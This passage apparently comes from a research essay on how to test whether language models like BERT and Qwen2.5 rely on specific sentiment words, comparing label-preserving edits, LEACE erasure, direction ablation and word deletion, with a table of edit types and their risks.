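A null result could be correct. Before editing any text, Ravuru and Srivastava screened the patterns by checking BERT's predictions on texts where a pattern appears with the opposite label, such as positive reviews that contain "terrible". All eight IMDB patterns passed, meaning that BERT predicted each pattern's usual label more often on such reviews than on reviews without the pattern. The null result therefore came from the editing stage alone. Passing the screening doesn't prove that BERT relies on the patterns, because a positive review that contains "terrible" probably includes other criticism too.

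Ribeiro and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that BERT was nearly perfect on sentences with a single sentiment word, which makes it very unlikely that BERT ignores such words in general.

Long reviews nearly always contain several cues to the label, so a model trained on IMDB may learn to depend little on any one word. But label-preserving edits can't distinguish a model that gives "terrible" almost no weight from one that gives it a lot of weight along with a dozen other words.

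### Erasing a direction instead of a word

Ravuru and Srivastava also intervened inside the model using LEACE, which changes the vectors that represent a text so that no linear classifier can use them to detect a given feature. When they used it to erase the eight IMDB patterns, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. This seems to contradict the result of the edits.

A simplified model of the vector explains how both can be true. Let

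h = s·u + r

where s measures how negative the review is overall, u is the direction in which the vector stores this, and r is everything else. Let c be 1 if the review contains "bad", "worst" or "terrible" and 0 otherwise. If r is unrelated to c, then

cov(h, c) = cov(s, c)·u

A linear classifier can use h to predict c whenever this covariance isn't zero, so LEACE has to remove the direction u, and s along with it. In the IMDB counts, 75% of the reviews that match the pattern are negative, compared with 38% of the others, so s and c are correlated. Erasing the pattern therefore erases the overall verdict, even in reviews that contain none of the three words, whereas editing out one word might only change s from 5 to 4. Ravuru and Srivastava give much the same explanation and call erasure the coarser intervention.

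The fall in accuracy shows that BERT's output depends on sentiment information in the vector, but not that it depends on the listed words. Mueller points out that dependence doesn't always carry over from one step in a causal chain to the next. In his example, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducked. His survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since he would have lived without it. Similarly, "terrible" can change s, and the output can depend on s, without the output depending noticeably on "terrible".

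#### Information that is present but hardly used

A model can also contain sentiment information but make little use of it. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, searched two small Qwen2.5 language models for directions that correspond to eight emotions, such as joy and anger. A simple classifier that received only a text's position along these directions labelled 82% of SST-2 sentences correctly for the smaller model and 79% for the larger one. When they removed the whole emotion component from one layer, the models' own accuracy fell by just 1.5 and 4.2 points, respectively.

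The models could make up for the loss because they represent sentiment in other ways too. At least half of the direction that best separates positive from negative sentences, measured by squared length, lies outside the part that Khan and colleagues removed. The models' representation of sentiment is redundant in the same way as a long review.

Any change to a layer can do some damage, so they also removed random directions for comparison, scaling the removal so that both changed the vectors by the same amount. On SST-2, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 0.66 and 0.57 points more than removing random ones. Neither difference was significant after correction for eight comparisons. Unlike Ravuru and Srivastava, they report confidence intervals, which run from −0.53 to 1.72 and from −0.20 to 1.19 when adjusted for the number of comparisons. Someone who had decided in advance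 to treat differences under 2 points as negligible could therefore conclude that the extra loss was negligible.

The scaled removal was a weak intervention. Judging by the figures reported for tweets, it removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The result shows the effect of a partial removal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the models use the component.

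*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports much larger effects. Removing a single axis from positive to negative emotion lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 5 to 37 points in three language models, while removing a random direction lowered it by at most 0.88 points. But the predictions came from a separate logistic regression, trained on the unaltered vectors of the same layer. Unlike the Qwen models, it had no later layers that could recover the sentiment from elsewhere. The experiment shows more clearly that sentiment is stored along this axis than how the models reach their own answers.

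In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on SST-2 and other datasets. They found another mismatch between what is visible inside a model and what matters for its output, because the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were mostly not those with the most important components for the task.

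### Choosing a different edit

Researchers can use several methods instead of a label-preserving rewrite, and a null result would mean something different for each. All but the last two rows of the table use "The acting is terrible" as the example.

| Edit | Example | Meaning of a null result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving rewrite | "The acting ruins every scene" | Very little | The new words provide the same evidence |
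| Deletion | "The acting is" | The model doesn't need the word in this text | Broken grammar changes the output |
| Neutral replacement | "The acting is British" | The model doesn't need the word in this text | The new word has its own association |
| Label-flipping edit | "The acting is superb" | Neither word matters much to the model, or other words outweigh both | Either word may have caused a shift |
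| Insertion | "Terrible" added to a plot summary | The word has little effect by itself | The model already leans to one side |
| Joint removal | All sentiment words deleted from a review | The model relies on something else | Nobody can tell which word mattered |

Deleting a word or replacing it with a neutral one is most useful in short sentences with a single sentiment word. A null result there would suggest that the model doesn't use the word. In a long review, it could also occur because other words provide the same evidence.

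Deleting words produces text unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) that a model can't have learned from data how to respond to such text, so its output depends partly on chance factors such as the random seed. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on SST-2 and removed the same random tokens from the test sentences in five different ways. The method of removal would make no difference if only the missing information mattered.

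Replacing the vectors of the missing tokens with zeros made BERT up to 10.5 points less accurate than using the mask token, which was part of its pretraining. Cutting the tokens out made RoBERTa up to 4.7 points less accurate than leaving them in place and making the attention mechanism skip them. A shift of several points after a deletion may therefore have little to do with the deleted word.

Hase and colleagues recommend adding texts with missing words to the training data, each with the label of the original. On SNLI, this made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts and almost eliminated the differences between methods. But the added training can also change the reliance that a researcher wants to measure. The model learns to call a review negative from the remaining words when "terrible" is missing. A later deletion test could then find no effect because the training had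 removed the model's reliance on the word.

Inserting a word into neutral text avoids redundancy because the text contains no other sentiment words. But models trained without a neutral label, like those Ribeiro and colleagues tested, rarely treat neutral text as neutral. If the model already gives a plot summary a 0.98 probability of being negative, adding "terrible" can't raise it by more than 0.02. Adding a positive word would be more informative.

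Joint removal deals with redundancy directly. Li and colleagues used a version of it, masking all the tokens that another language model had picked as most indicative of sentiment, to find the components important for sentiment. When they used other tokens instead of the mask, the rankings of connections inside the model correlated with the original ranking at only 0.71 to 0.72, so the choice of replacement also affected these results.

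Ravuru and Srivastava also removed patterns together when several occurred in the same text, at least on MNLI and CivilComments. They argue that the measured shift is therefore an upper bound on each pattern's contribution. This would be true if the edits only deleted words and the patterns all favoured the same label, but edits that also insert words with the same meaning can cancel most of the shift. Their lists also omit many words of criticism, such as "dull" and "pointless", which would remain in the review.

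The most informative experiment on IMDB would probably be to replace a review's sentiment words with neutral ones, one at a time in random order, and record the logit after each replacement. If the model adds up the words' contributions, the logit should fall a little at every step. If it uses only the strongest word, the logit should stay nearly constant until no equally strong word is left, and then drop. If it doesn't use sentiment words, the logit should hardly change even after all of them are replaced.
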